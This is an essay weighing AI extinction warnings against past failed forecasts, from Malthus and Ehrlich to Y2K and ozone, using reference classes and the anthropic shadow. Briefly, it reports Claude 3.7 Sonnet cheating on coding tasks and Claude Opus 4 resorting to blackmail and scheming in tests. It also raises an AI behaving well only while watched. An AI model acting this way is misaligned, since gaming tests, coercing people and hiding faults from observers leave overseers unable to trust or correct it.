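Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that AI does have its own way of correcting mistakes. They run Mechanize, an AI company that critics accuse of helping to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. Cars, planes and electricity became safe, they write, because engineers put a version into use, saw what went wrong and changed the next one. Language models have improved the same way. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI's models became far better at doing what users asked through a long series of patches, without anyone first discovering a general solution. Commercial pressure helps, since few businesses will pay for an assistant that ignores their instructions.

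Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares answered this kind of argument in advance in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that engineers can learn from mistakes while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, but argue that once it is strong enough, a mistake is final, so the methods people have by then must work "on the first try". Barnett and colleagues question why there should be such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in the same middle ground, where their faults do damage that people survive and learn from.

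The middle ground probably exists, but the worst faults might not show there. An AI that behaved well only because it was being watched, or because it could not yet win, would pass every test and give engineers nothing to fix. Barnett and colleagues compare this worry to suspecting that a colleague's homemade cookies are poisoned. But people trust the cookies because they have long experience of colleagues, and nobody has any experience of minds much more capable than their own. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right to complain that someone who treats good behaviour as a possible disguise can explain away any amount of it.

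The cases that Yudkowsky and Soares cite from real systems fit both accounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, regularly cheated on coding tasks, and its successor Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming in tests. People caught these faults early, as the optimists would expect, but the faults involve dishonesty, which makes later faults harder to catch.

A company loses sales when its product annoys customers, so it fixes the problem. It has less incentive to slow down to prevent extinction, because most of the people who would die are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Commercial incentives therefore correct AI only partly, and they work best on small, visible faults. Ehrlich's failure can't establish that they will also work on large ones, because the forces that proved him wrong were prices, plant breeding and smaller families.

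### Who agreed with the warnings

*Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* reports that politicians, demographers and the general public rapidly accepted Malthus's view. Ehrlich had less support among demographers. *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* recounts that the Population Association of America devoted a 1949 dinner session to criticising two earlier writers in the same vein, Osborn and Vogt. In 1968 the association's president, Ansley Coale, implicitly criticised *The Population Bomb* in his address to members, arguing that even a much smaller American population could poison its air and water if nobody regulated the waste. A few demographers did join the cause, most notably Kingsley Davis, who sat on the board of the campaign group Zero Population Growth.

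The head of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted *The Population Bomb* published in time to influence the 1968 election, and the Ehrlichs drafted it from lecture notes in about three weeks, Smithsonian Magazine reports.

The AI warning has much better support from the relevant specialists than Ehrlich's prologue, which lacked the backing of Coale and most other leading demographers. In 2023 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

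A sceptic can fairly reply that knowing how to build AI does not make the signatories experts on how civilisations end, and that company heads may gain from making their products sound powerful. The sceptic can also point out that Malthus had the experts on his side and was still wrong. Expert support therefore separates the AI warning from Ehrlich's but not from Malthus's.

### Too early and too late

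Ehrlich always erred by expecting harm too soon, and most of the harm he predicted did not come. Recent forecasts about AI have tended to err the other way, by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events), AI researchers, company heads, the public and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Only the company heads were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

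| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd's own forecast) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person three hours, done with 80% reliability (most forecasters) | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
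| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

The record is less lopsided than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year were close on most tests. Forecasters expected models to score 40 percent on FrontierMath, and they reached 40.7 percent. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the forecasts were 20 points too low. Todd estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends in runaway AI. On that estimate, the scenario predicted events somewhat too early, as Ehrlich did, but by far less.

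All of this concerns what AI can do, not what harm it will cause. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. Ehrlich's forecast also had these two parts. He correctly predicted that population would keep growing fast, and it has more than doubled since 1968, but he was badly wrong about what that growth would do to people. Good forecasts of AI capability correspond to the part Ehrlich got right, so they don't show that predictions of harm from AI are reliable.

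### What Malthus got from history

When Malthus wrote in 1798, the long historical record supported him. For thousands of years, better farming had mostly produced more people rather than richer people. He is now usually cited as a pessimist who should have trusted human progress, but most of the progress that makes him look foolish came after he wrote.

A careful forecaster of the time who ignored theory and just counted generations would have agreed with Malthus. If a hundred generations in a row had failed to escape poverty, Laplace's rule of succession would have given the next one about a 1 percent chance of escaping it. Godwin and Condorcet had far less evidence for their claim that the future would be unlike the past, but they came closer to the truth on living standards.

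Both sides of the debate can cite Malthus. He wrongly predicted misery, which counts against others who predict disaster. But he also relied on a pattern that had held for millennia, just before industry broke it. This counts against the argument that no technology will end civilisation because none has so far. A sceptic can accept that long patterns sometimes break and still expect AI to be harmless, since the change Malthus missed was for the better.

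Things turned out better for people than Malthus and Ehrlich predicted, but many other species fared much worse as humans rose. Their history is another reference class for AI warnings.

### Other classes, other numbers

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zachary Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the danger from superhuman AI from reference classes alone, before adding any argument about how such an AI would work. He used one of his six classes, the power of governments and corporations, only to estimate how much of the world's resources AI might control. The other five gave figures for the risk of extinction within 50 years.

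| Reference class | What he measured | Average chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | Share of other species that died out after one arrived | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Inventions that might have seemed able to end humanity, and did not | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Recorded accidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% |
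| Known extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, germ warfare and the like | 0.005% |

The figure for intelligent species starts from the megafauna, the large animals of the last ice age. About half of these species died out soon after humans reached them. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions that the other seven had caused. Dividing by eight gives 6.25 percent per species of ape, and dividing by the 450 or so species of primate gives 0.11 percent. He then had to convert the time scale, because humans took thousands of years to cause these extinctions and his question covered fifty. One method assumed that AI would work at the pace of a biological species. Another counted computations, and by that measure a superhuman AI might do as much thinking in a few decades as all of humanity had done since the ice age.

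The class of threatening inventions is the closest to the sceptics' argument. Freitas-Groff listed past inventions that an observer might reasonably have feared and applied a relative of Laplace's rule. After *n* such inventions and no extinction, it puts the chance for the next one at

1/(2*n* + 2)

For nine kinds of invention, Freitas-Groff's formula gives 1/20, or 5 percent, while Laplace's rule gives 1/11, or 9 percent. The two formulas differ only in their assumptions before any evidence comes in, and Freitas-Groff thinks even his version gives too high a figure.

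He also asked how dangerous such inventions could be before humanity's survival so far became very surprising. If each kind of invention had a chance *r* of ending humanity, the chance of surviving nine kinds would be (1 − *r*)⁹, which falls to 1 percent only when *r* is about 40 percent. Surviving nine is therefore not enough to rule out a high risk from each, and a sceptic who wants to show that the risk is very low needs a longer list or some other argument.

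Freitas-Groff gave most weight to intelligent species, then to known extinction threats, and much less to the rest. Depending on how he combined and interpreted them, his estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Much of that range comes from the choice between two kinds of average. The ordinary average of 10 percent and 0.001 percent is about 5 percent, because the larger number dominates. Their geometric average, the square root of their product, is 0.1 percent. For his 50-year figures, the ordinary average is 3.75 percent and the geometric average is 0.03 percent, more than a hundred times lower.

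His figures are rough, and he presents them as a starting point. He calls the extrapolation from AI accidents uninformative because so few have killed anyone, and much of the rest depends on what he chose to count. Even so, most of the classes don't support the view that doom is more likely than not, and several give estimates too high to justify a sceptic in ignoring the risk.

### Why no rule picks the class

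Yudkowsky argues in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that a forecaster can't avoid these choices by finding the one correct class, because there isn't one. He was answering a blogger who had classed belief in a technological singularity, a sudden takeoff in machine intelligence, with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly failed every time. The economist Robin Hanson preferred to compare the singularity with earlier jumps in the speed of growth. By his figures, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, the number of farmers doubled every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson extrapolated to a next stage that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky offered the origin of life as a third comparison and called the whole exercise "reference class tennis". He wrote that, whatever happens, people will afterwards find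 that it resembled whichever class fits the outcome.

Yudkowsky also reviewed the evidence for the outside view, which means predicting from how similar cases turned out. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before. The new essay resembled the past ones as closely as those resembled each other, and Yudkowsky doubts that the method deserves the same trust where this is not so. People now also use "outside view" to mean extrapolating trends, going along with the majority or finding a claim too weird to believe. Studies like the one on essays don't support those uses.

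Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion, and that the real issue was whose concepts had the better record. An outside view uses simple features that have proved useful before, while an inside view relies on longer chains of inference from concepts like "self-improvement" that nobody has tested much. This difference is a fair reason to prefer the outside view when two estimates are otherwise equal, but someone still has to choose which features to use.

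Yudkowsky's barrel shows the problem with using Malthus and Ehrlich as a class. Both wrote about food and population, so they resemble each other much more than either resembles a warning about AI. AI doesn't stand out in a longer, more varied list like Lewis's, which includes famine, pandemics and global war, but the items on that list have little in common except that people feared them. Such a list provides some evidence about how readily people raise alarms, but much less about how machines will behave.

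Freitas-Groff accepts that people can pick whichever reference class suits their conclusion, but he thinks the exercise is useful anyway. Some classes are more plausible than others, and a forecaster who lays out several can see which one most affects the estimate. In his results, worry about AI depends heavily on the comparison with what humans did to other animals. His figure for that class is 6.7 percent, so anyone who gives the class at least a tenth of the weight in an ordinary average can't end up below 0.67 percent, however safe the other classes look. A sceptic who wants a lower estimate has to explain why the comparison with animals deserves almost no weight.

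A forecaster can then adjust the estimate using details about AI. If the weighted classes give 3 percent, the odds are 3 to 97. Evidence that is five times as likely in a world where AI is going to kill everyone as in one where it isn't raises the odds to 15 to 97, or about 13 percent, while evidence that is five times as likely in the safe world lowers the probability to about 0.6 percent.

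## What the list of failed forecasts leaves out

A list of failed forecasts can mislead even if every entry is accurate. It may leave out warnings that came true, and it may include some that failed only because people acted on them. No list of any kind can include a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write the list.

### Who picks the examples

In a 2023 public debate on whether AI threatens humanity, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun recalled that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought nobody could breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar case that year with fire and the myth of Prometheus. Others have compared the fear of AI to old fears of coffee. The implied argument is that people usually overestimate the dangers of a new technology, so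 they are probably overestimating the dangers of AI.

Critics reply that the list shows survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed a filter. The technologies on it, such as fire, writing, printing, trains and coffee, all turned out well. It leaves out passenger airships, which anyone would have been right to warn against. The examples support only a narrower premise, that people overestimate the dangers of technologies that turn out to be safe. To apply that premise to AI, LeCun and Andreessen would have to assume that AI is safe, which is what they set out to show.

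Suppose that 40 of 100 past warnings came true and 60 failed. A random sample of ten has less than one chance in 200 of being all failures, so getting ten failures that way would be strong evidence that most warnings fail. But someone who picks only from the failures will always get ten, even if 90 of the 100 warnings came true. Their list shows only that at least ten warnings failed.

LeCun and Andreessen could answer that they are illustrating a general human tendency to panic. But people also tend to ignore danger, as they did for decades with tobacco. To know which tendency to correct for, someone has to count both the false alarms and the ignored dangers.

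Some of the mocked warnings were also partly right. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did organise in them. Writing did make people worse at memorising, and machines did put textile workers out of work. Sceptics object that these harms were far smaller than the end of civilisation, and that picking out the warnings that came true is as bad as picking out those that failed. Both objections are fair, but the first also counts against LeCun's list, because the warnings about memory and train travel weren't prophecies of doom either.

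People who worry about AI choose their examples too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but experts have also been right, as when they said that perpetual motion is impossible. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* covered only warnings that people ignored until the harm was done, so its readers could easily conclude that warnings are nearly always right.

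### Attempts at a fair count

In *The Global Warming Alarm*, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tried to replace anecdotes with a procedure by searching the literature and asking experts for past alarms that resembled the one over climate change. They kept 26 of 71 suggestions. Each of the 26 predicted catastrophe from human effects on the environment, had the backing of experts, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action. They judged that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate. Malthus and Ehrlich are both on their list, but a version from 2010 also includes the alarms that asbestos caused lung disease and that lead in petrol caused brain damage, and both substances did enormous harm.

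The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, checked two of Green and Armstrong's entries on subjects he knew. One was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and is usually estimated to cause several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong had scored that forecast −1, their code for an effect in the opposite direction, which would imply that breathing radon saves lives. Choosing cases carefully is little use if the people who score them get the outcomes wrong.

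In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner examined examples that sceptics cite. They collected 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment by searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewing experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. Most came from a handful of books. Hansen and Tickner then checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies or, where there were none, against national reviews and journal articles. They called a case a false positive only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the risk did not exist.

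| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that no regulator acted on | 11 | The measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Remedy would have brought risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

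Besides saccharin, the false positives were swine flu in 1976, a maize disease and food irradiation. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare, but much of that result comes from their definition. The claim that the measles vaccine causes autism was false, but they don't count it because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. If all eleven unregulated alarms were false, the table would have 15 false alarms and 28 real dangers, with 45 cases undecided or mixed. The standard of proof also favours the warnings, since a case stays open until scientists are confident there is no harm.

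The sample can't show how often warnings turn out to be false, because it includes only warnings that critics had called false alarms. It does show that those critics were not very reliable, since almost a third of the supposed false alarms, including radon, were real dangers.

The closest thing to a fair sample comes from Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who examined how 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 had turned out a generation later. He took the cases from another researcher's 1977 book, so he could not select them to favour either side. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in Resources, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

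Laplace's rule shows how much the missing successes matter. Under the rule, after *s* successes in *n* cases, the chance that the next warning is valid is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Mazur's full record gives 19/33, or 58 percent. Someone who knew only about the 13 failures would get 1/15, or about 7 percent.

Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was true. Warnings that came out of ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. A warning was also more likely to be true if it appeared on its own rather than among many other scares. The amount of hype made no difference, which supports the view that a fear's popularity is little evidence of whether it is justified. These signs conflict for AI, because both leading researchers and campaigners have issued warnings, and the press was already full of alarm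 about it.

None of Mazur's 31 controversies was about human extinction, so the 58 percent figure is not an estimate of the danger from AI. But it contradicts the claim that frightening warnings about technology nearly always turn out wrong.

### Warnings that people acted on

A self-defeating forecast is a warning that fails because people acted on it, but a list of failures doesn't distinguish it from a foolish one. The usual example is the millennium bug, or Y2K. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Some forecasters expected power, banking and transport to collapse. Almost nothing went wrong on the night, after preparations that cost about $300 billion according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, and up to $500 billion according to other estimates.

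In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2004) argues that the money spent preparing for Y2K was mostly wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Eastern Europe did almost nothing. A British business group advised travellers to stay away from Italy for five weeks. If preparations had prevented a disaster elsewhere, these places should have had one, but their problems were insignificant too. There was also evidence before 2000. Gartner, a consultancy that had helped raise the alarm, estimated that 35 percent of failures would come during 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year. No critical system was reported to have failed that year, so Quiggin thinks fixing things as they broke would have been enough.

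Quiggin had been a public sceptic before the changeover, so he was also defending his own forecast. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues, on the other side, that poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping with breakdowns. Rankin, in *Rankin On Thursday*, a column from the month of the changeover, notes that the Gambia, which had done little, did have major problems. Unprepared countries may also have benefited from software that American companies had already repaired. This last explanation fits Italy best, since it was neither poor nor short of computers. The bug was real, and the repairs prevented many minor failures, but there is little evidence that they prevented a collapse.

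The comparison is clearer with swine flu, where people heeded a warning that turned out to be a false alarm. In early 1976 a new strain infected twelve soldiers at an American army base and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918, and President Gerald Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because of a rare nerve disease among the vaccinated. The epidemic never came. Vaccination doesn't explain this, because, as Hansen and Tickner point out, swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

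The ozone layer is the best example of a warning that worked. Chemists warned in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the layer that blocks most ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut production of the gases in 1987. Slides from CHE (2013), an environmental health network, cite a United Nations estimate that this action prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. Those figures compare the real world with a modelled one, because all countries share one atmosphere and none could serve as an unprotected comparison. But the damage had begun before anyone acted, scientists understood the chemistry, and the gases declined once factories stopped making them. There is no comparable evidence that Y2K was going to be a catastrophe.

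Ehrlich can't defend his famine forecast by saying that his warning prompted the action that prevented the famines. His prologue said that no crash programme could prevent them, so if one did, the forecast was wrong about that too. The Green Revolution was also under way before his book appeared, so his warning didn't start it.

Lower birth rates reduce the number of people to feed too slowly to have prevented the famines Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s, even if, as his admirers might argue, *The Population Bomb* helped bring those rates down. If a campaign inspired by the book had immediately cut world population growth from 2 percent a year to 1.5 percent, the population after five years would have been about 2.5 percent smaller than otherwise. That could have eased a shortage, but it would hardly have prevented one severe enough to starve hundreds of millions of people within the decade.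 Lower birth rates did much more to relieve pressure on food in later decades.

The defence that a warning helped prevent the disaster is easier to make for AI, because most AI warnings are conditional on what people build and how carefully they build it. If companies make AI safe because of the warnings, later sceptics may count those warnings as failures. But anyone can make this defence for any disaster that didn't happen. A forecaster who uses it needs the kind of evidence that exists for ozone, either harm that had already begun or a cause that people demonstrably removed.

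### What survivors can learn from surviving

Suppose ten people have each forecast human extinction on different grounds and all ten were wrong. Their record is less reassuring than it seems, because if any of them had been right, nobody would be left to observe it. This distortion is called an observation selection effect. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the part of history that it hides the "anthropic shadow".

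| Chance that each forecast comes true | Chance that all ten fail | Chance that a surviving observer sees ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 1 |

Ćirković and his colleagues were mainly interested in natural disasters such as asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions. In their example, an eruption has a chance *P* = 0.5 of happening in a given period, and humanity has a chance *Q* = 0.1 of surviving it. Among the histories in which humans are still alive afterwards, the share that contain an eruption is

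*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*) = 0.05/0.55 = 1/11

Survivors would therefore find an eruption in their past only 9 percent of the time, although the true chance was 50 percent. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the true risk is 5.5 times the risk estimated from the record. The gap widens as *Q*, the chance of surviving an eruption, shrinks, and for events that nobody could survive they write that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". If that is right, the failure of every extinction forecast so far is no evidence about whether the next one will fail.

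The Oxford philosopher Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that our survival is itself evidence that the risk was low. If each forecast had a 1 percent chance of coming true, ten failures are more than 900 times as likely as they would be if each had a 50 percent chance. Someone who first considered the two figures equally likely should now be 99.9 percent sure of the lower one. The last column of the table leaves out this evidence because it shows only what can be learned once survival is taken as given.

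The same oversight explains the factor of 5.5. People who know that the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 should indeed expect to find few eruptions in their past. It does not follow that people who find few eruptions should infer a chance of 1 in 2. Suppose the record shows two eruptions in 22 periods, a rate of 1 in 11. If the true chance is *p*, the probability of a particular history like this one, with humanity surviving both times, is

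*p*²(1 − *p*)²⁰ × 0.1²

This is about 5,000 times as large for *p* = 1/11 as for *p* = 1/2. The chance of surviving the two eruptions, 0.1², is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. The rate in the record is therefore a good estimate of the true rate.

Thomas compares the dispute to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Catching only large fish normally doesn't show whether the pond has small ones. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the holes suggest that it has no small fish. Similarly, a researcher who seeks out people aged 100 learns little about their diet from the fact that none died young, but would learn a great deal by picking the same people at random in their youth and finding them all alive at 100.

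It isn't obvious which researcher humanity resembles, so Thomas imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth all along and would have lived on if humans had died out. The anthropic shadow doesn't affect her evidence, so she would take humanity's long survival as a sign that the risk is low. A human who knows the same history has the same evidence, except that the human knows "I am the human" and the Martian knows "I am the Martian". Thomas doesn't see why that difference should change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

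Thomas admits that his argument depends on the disputed question of how people should reason about the fact that they exist. But the Martian example is hard to answer, and he seems to have the stronger case. That restores some of the sceptics' evidence, though less than they might hope, because ten failures are only 1.5 times as likely if each forecast had a 1 percent chance of coming true as if each had a 5 percent chance.

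Some evidence avoids the problem because it would exist whether or not humans had survived. Ćirković and colleagues suggest counting craters on the Moon, where erosion is weak, and exploding stars in other galaxies. Both have limits. For example, astronomers can't date most lunar craters precisely, and many of the large ones come from one unusually violent period about four billion years ago. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark instead used the ages of planets. If some cosmic event often destroyed everything in its region of space, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before it struck. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such events happen less than once in a billion years.

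The Moon's craters are evidence of how often large asteroids strike, including those big enough to have left nobody on Earth to record them. There is no comparable evidence for AI, because nobody has found another civilisation that built it. The nearest substitute is a record of smaller disasters, which leave people alive to count them.

### Using the replies together

If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, billions of others would have survived to know about it, so the anthropic shadow is no excuse for Malthus's or Ehrlich's failed forecasts, even if Thomas is wrong. Defenders of AI warnings can use it only to discount the record of other extinction forecasts, and they must first show that famine forecasts belong in a separate class.

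That separation also excludes most of their good examples, because leaded petrol, the ozone hole and Mazur's 18 valid warnings did not threaten to kill everyone. Will Petillo, however, argues in *Memetic Judo #1*, a collection of replies to the charge that AI safety advocates are doomsday prophets, that doomsday warnings with strong expert support have a good record. He discounts Malthus as "not really a doomsday prediction per se" but counts the ozone hole as a success, though the harm avoided was mostly cancer and cataracts. He also counts nuclear war as a true warning that cooperation averted. He may be right, but we can't tell how likely a war was from the fact that it didn't happen.

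A defender of AI warnings can compare them with the broad class of warnings about serious harm, many of which came true, but then the famine forecasts count fully as failures. The defender can instead compare them only with forecasts of extinction, which excludes Malthus and Ehrlich but leaves no successes to cite. It would be cheating to take the successes from the broad class and use the narrow one to dismiss the failures.

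Sceptics of AI risk also have to choose which past warnings to compare it with. Counting only predictions of human extinction would exclude Malthus and Ehrlich, their two most famous examples. If they include Ehrlich's famines, they should also include other warnings of serious harm, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol, which proved correct.
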